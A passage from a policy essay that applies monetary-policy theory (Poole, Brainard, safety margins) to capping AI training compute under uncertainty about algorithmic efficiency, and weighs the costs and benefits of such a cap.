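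If efficiency drift doubles the effective compute developers get from each FLOP, effective compute doubles under a cap. Under a tax, the cost of effective compute halves, and the result depends on how much more of it developers then want. If they want 1.5 times as much, they use 25% fewer FLOP, and effective compute grows less than it would under a cap. If they want three times as much, they use 50% more FLOP, and effective compute grows more than it would under a cap. Developers have expanded compute rapidly while efficiency improved, although investors' money explains part of that, so a cap looks like the safer choice against drift.

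Poole's reasoning also helps in choosing which quantity to cap. If a regulator can control FLOP to within 0.05 OOM but efficiency differs from expectations by 0.3 OOM, effective compute will typically miss its target by about 0.3 OOM. A limit based on log-perplexity or test scores with a measurement error of 0.2 OOM would then be better, even though the regulator controls those measures less precisely than FLOP.

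### Brainard on doing less

Three years before Poole, Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the instrument works. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) sets out the result for interest rates, which amounts to

change in interest rate = (inflation gap ÷ b) × 1 ÷ (1 + c²)

The inflation gap is how far inflation would exceed its target if the bank did nothing. The average fall in inflation from a one-point rise in the interest rate is b. The uncertainty about that effect is c, the effect's standard deviation divided by its average.

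A bank facing a two-point gap would raise its rate by two points if it were certain that each point of increase closed one point of the gap. If one point is only the average effect, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bank should raise the rate by only 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 points. A larger increase would close more of the gap on average, but it would also increase the bank's error about the effect, and beyond 1.6 points the extra uncertainty outweighs the gain. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the central banker Alan Blinder's summary of the principle, which is to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". The Federal Reserve (2024) links the principle to Friedman, who was right about the importance of uncertainty although his rule "fared less well".

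Brainard's result favours small cuts in compute only if the regulator is unsure how strongly a cut works, and most of the uncertainty about efficiency is of another kind. If efficiency differs from the regulator's forecast by 0.3 OOM, it does so whether the regulator has cut compute by 10% or by 60%, so a smaller cut doesn't reduce the error. When uncertainty is of this kind and misses in either direction are equally bad, the standard result is that the policymaker should ignore the uncertainty. Brainard's caution still applies to the part of efficiency growth that depends on compute for experiments, because nobody knows how far a cut would slow it.

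Doubt about the whole model can call for stronger action. The Bank of England article describes how the economist Thomas Sargent looked for the rule whose worst outcome was least bad. In his model, that rule could respond more forcefully than the ordinary rule, because the main danger was that a disturbance would last longer than expected. In 1983, Friedman underestimated how long a disturbance to velocity would last, and a regulator could easily make the same mistake about efficiency.

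### A safety margin

Both Poole and Brainard assume that a miss of a given size is equally bad in either direction. If too much growth is worse than too little, the regulator should allow less compute as uncertainty grows. The formula becomes

allowance = target − expected efficiency growth − z × standard deviation

where z depends on how sure the regulator wants to be. For 95% confidence, and surprises that follow a normal distribution, z is 1.645.

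Take a target of 0.7 OOM a year for effective compute, expected efficiency growth of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Without a margin, compute may grow by 0.1 OOM, or 26%. With 95% confidence the allowance is

0.7 − 0.6 − 1.645 × 0.3 = −0.39 OOM

and compute has to fall by about 60%.

If each extra 0.1 OOM of growth above the target does k times as much harm as each 0.1 OOM of growth lost below it, the best confidence level for staying at or below the target is k ÷ (k + 1). The table shows the results for the example.

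| Harm of an overshoot compared with an undershoot | Best confidence level | Allowance (OOM) | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | +0.10 | Grows by 26% |
| 4 times | 80% | −0.15 | Falls by 30% |
| 9 times | 90% | −0.28 | Falls by 48% |
| 19 times | 95% | −0.39 | Falls by 60% |
| 99 times | 99% | −0.60 | Falls by 75% |

People who disagree about the danger of AI will choose different rows, even if they accept the same efficiency estimates. Someone who thinks lost progress is as bad as excess progress should want no margin.

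Better measurement reduces the margin needed. If the standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the 95% allowance would be −0.15 OOM, a 29% cut. Developers could then train with about three-quarters more compute at the same level of confidence, so companies that helped the regulator measure efficiency would benefit as a group.

The margin needed over several years depends on whether surprises persist. If each year's surprise is independent of the last, good and bad years partly cancel, and a regulator who cares only about the total after four years could halve the yearly margin. If a surprise means that the trend has changed, as it did for M1 velocity after 1981, the errors add up and the regulator needs the full margin every year.

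A normal distribution may also understate the chance of a very large surprise. If AI systems took over research and efficiency grew by 3 OOM in a year, the example's margin of 0.49 would make little difference. The margin protects against ordinary drift, and the regulator would need another instrument to handle a jump that large.

### Whether an imperfect cap is worth having

Supporters of an imperfect cap can point out that it still slows progress. If efficiency triples every year, even Nardo's unadjusted 0.2 OOM cap would delay effective compute by about five months for each year it lasted. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation, since they can exempt small developers.

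By running a cap, officials could also learn how to run a better one. AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether aggressive limits would be good today, but they all favour trying moderate ones now. That would build know-how and set a precedent before the limits have to be strict. Germany's money-growth targets are some evidence for this view, because the Bundesbank had to explain itself in public even in the years when it missed them.

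The timing of the delay is a weakness, though. AI Futures Project finds that if companies may devote only a constant share of compute to making models more capable, most of the extra time comes at fairly low levels of capability. It would prefer to have that time later, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems could do more of the safety work. A loose cap adopted early might use up political support and part of the lead over China before they mattered most.

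Critics also fear that a compute cap would give false assurance, as Canada's M1 targets did. The old export controls are another warning, since *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds that they stayed in force for nearly seven years after their measure had lost any significant relation to their purpose. On ChinaTalk in September 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause". If he is right about measurement, officials could not tell whether their cap was working.

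Ending a cap can also be dangerous. AI Futures Project warns that a compute overhang could make AI progress very fast if an international agreement collapsed. Sterling M3 jumped in a similar way after the corset ended, but a jump in AI progress would be more serious.

A strict cap avoids some of these problems but delays the benefits of AI. Fist and Khan warn against taking a slowdown lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. With the 95% margin, effective compute would grow by about 0.21 OOM a year instead of the intended 0.7 if efficiency grew exactly as expected. A thousandfold increase would then take more than fourteen years instead of a little over four.

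Fist, Khan and their colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They also fear that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. In case slowing down becomes necessary, they would define thresholds of serious risk in advance. Once a company crossed one, they would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Until then, they want policies that have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive. A cap with the 95% margin is not such a policy, because it cuts training compute by 60% in its first year whether or not the danger is real.
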